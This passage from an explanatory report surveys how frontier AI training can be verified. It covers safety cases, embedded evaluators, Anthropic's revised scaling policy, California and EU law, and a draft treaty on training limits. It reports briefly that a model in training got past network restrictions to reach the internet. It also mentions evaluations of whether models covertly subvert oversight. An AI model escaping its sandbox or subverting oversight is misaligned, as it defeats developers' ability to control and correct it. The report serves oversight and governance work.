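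The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a developer could complete all of pre-training without a safety case. They also don't ensure that a verifier could replay a run, since a safety case need not specify the seed or the order of the data.

OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The document names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers.

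In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned run, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

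OpenAI published the safety-case guidelines during that pause and resumed training without internet access on 1 October. About three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Singh notes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI takes its rules seriously, but it decided when each one began and ended.

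### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

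Anthropic started in October by giving a team from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Accenture fits that standard poorly. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Such ties distorted pollution auditors' reports in Gujarat.

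OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms Mowshowitz quotes with details from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training |
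| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which Apollo will have six people at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,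 Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

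Messages and conversations can lead an evaluator to questions that nobody at the company thought to raise. But even with full access, METR has no earlier commitments to compare OpenAI's checkpoints with. METR could make that comparison if OpenAI provided a Merkle root after each day of training.

Apollo Research's work comes closest to comparing a training run with an earlier declaration. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for subverting oversight. The test would be stronger if OpenAI had stated the claim, and what evidence would refute it, before the run.

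The pledges are voluntary, and so is the accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September, which commits them to using independent external auditors or evaluators. An evaluator who finds a broken promise can publish the finding, within the agreed limits, but can't fine the company or stop a training run.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the best-known promises about training in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

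Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. It argued that if it paused and others did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

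Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honest reporting. Declaring that a model had reached a higher level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any scheme has this flaw if a truthful report can lead to expense or delay for the developer and nobody else measures the capability.

Many outside observers considered the change a broken commitment, according to the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund are less severe. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because this would have been more embarrassing under the old pledge, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather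 it be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy broadened this exception, so that Anthropic could relax them if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards.

The new policy keeps the existing safeguards. It adds a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that covers some internal models as well as released ones. A third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Outside review of a risk report is guaranteed only if Anthropic has removed significant parts of the text and the report concerns a "highly capable" model, which is a very high bar. Williams and Freund write that the company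 will, for the most part, be "grading its own homework".

Anthropic could end its pledge by publishing a new document, but a trainer that has posted a Merkle root can't undo that commitment by posting another. Anthropic also had no deposit at stake, so it mainly risked losing trust. The change was public, whereas a secret breach of the old pledge would have been much harder to detect because outsiders could not measure the capabilities of a model still in training.

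A pledge to pause can bind a developer only if an outside party can measure the capability that triggers the pause, check that training has stopped, and impose a penalty that the developer can't cancel. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said that this was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. To verify such a delay, inspectors would have to account for the company's chips.

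### Laws that require documents

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may revise its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

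Companies can keep their more ambitious promises out of that framework. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves a similar purpose under both Californian and European law. It covers released models, but it covers internally used models only when the risk is that they might get around oversight.

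The EU AI Act requires more information about training itself. Developers of general-purpose models must document the training method, the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template that covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains.

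The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, when training may still be under way. The developer does not need the Commission's approval for the run.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties, giving misleading information or refusing access.

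The table sorts the promises and laws that already apply.

| Measure | Before or during training | Afterwards | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | Safety argument, dissent report and senior approval for frontier reinforcement learning | Auditors check the case | Internal only |
| Embedded evaluators | No fixed record of data or code | Outsiders test models and read records | Critical report |
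| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Minimum safeguards at certain capability levels | Risk reports and a yearly review of procedures | Loss of trust |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework | Reports on risks and incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Notice of runs above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, data summary, evaluations by the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

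The European fine is a much stronger deterrent than the Californian one. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion has a 10% chance of being caught and keeps its gains either way. One Californian fine would then outweigh a gain of at most $100,000, while the European maximum of $600 million would outweigh a gain of up to $60 million. Neither calculation includes lost customers or, in Europe, the loss from having to withdraw the model.

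A large fine gives developers a reason to describe their training truthfully, but it doesn't make a false description easier to detect. A photographer who reads a data summary may learn that the developer copied a website where her pictures appeared, but not whether a particular picture was in the dataset. The Commission can ask for more detail, but, like METR, it has no earlier commitments to compare the files with.

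Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. An audit may come months after a training run has ended, so it will depend on what the developer recorded during the run. California's auditor registry can make it easier to identify auditors, and perhaps to assign them at random, but it does not by itself give them access to a model's weights or training data.

### Permission before a run

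None of the measures in the table requires a government to approve a run in advance. A draft treaty from November 2025 would. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would set two limits:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
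- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from the coalition, whose inspectors would monitor them.

Smaller runs would need no permission. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. OPEN-1B, the openly replayable model with 1.61 billion parameters, was trained on 400 billion tokens, so it took about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations and would fall below both limits. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²² operations and need approval. DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴, would be illegal to train.

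The coalition would track chips and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities. Countries that refused to take part could face sanctions and export controls.

Approval before training sets what a developer may do, and monitoring has to show that the developer did nothing else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft also provides for rerunning declared work, but not for cryptographic proof of training. Of the eight proposals they compare, four include such proof and four include approval before training, but only two include both.

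The limits would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into such algorithms, although this research would be harder to monitor than chips. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

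OpenAI has since proposed a milder form of advance control. InfoCom reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to cross a set threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these standards. It appeared a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put forward legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development.

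OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. If OpenAI committed to a model's weights before somebody else chose the test text, a trusted evaluator could calculate the model's perplexity on that text.

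Such a test could become part of an industry standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Secure records without public commitments

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the developers' policies described here are not known to require publishing cryptographic commitments to training data or checkpoints. The closest is OpenAI's guideline on transcripts, under which developers should store records of what their models did in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use so that nobody can alter them later, for example in write-once storage.

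Write-once storage protects an investigation from accidental edits and from employees or AI agents who want to hide something. It gives outsiders less protection against the company, which runs the storage and decides what goes into it. The guideline concerns transcripts, so it would not create a fixed record of the weights or the full training dataset.

OpenAI could turn the archive into a commitment by regularly sending its Merkle root to METR or another outside organisation.

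Some companies may already do this privately, since developers publish only parts of their security rules and their contracts with evaluators. The detailed rules for newer laws, including those for the Illinois audits, could still require it.
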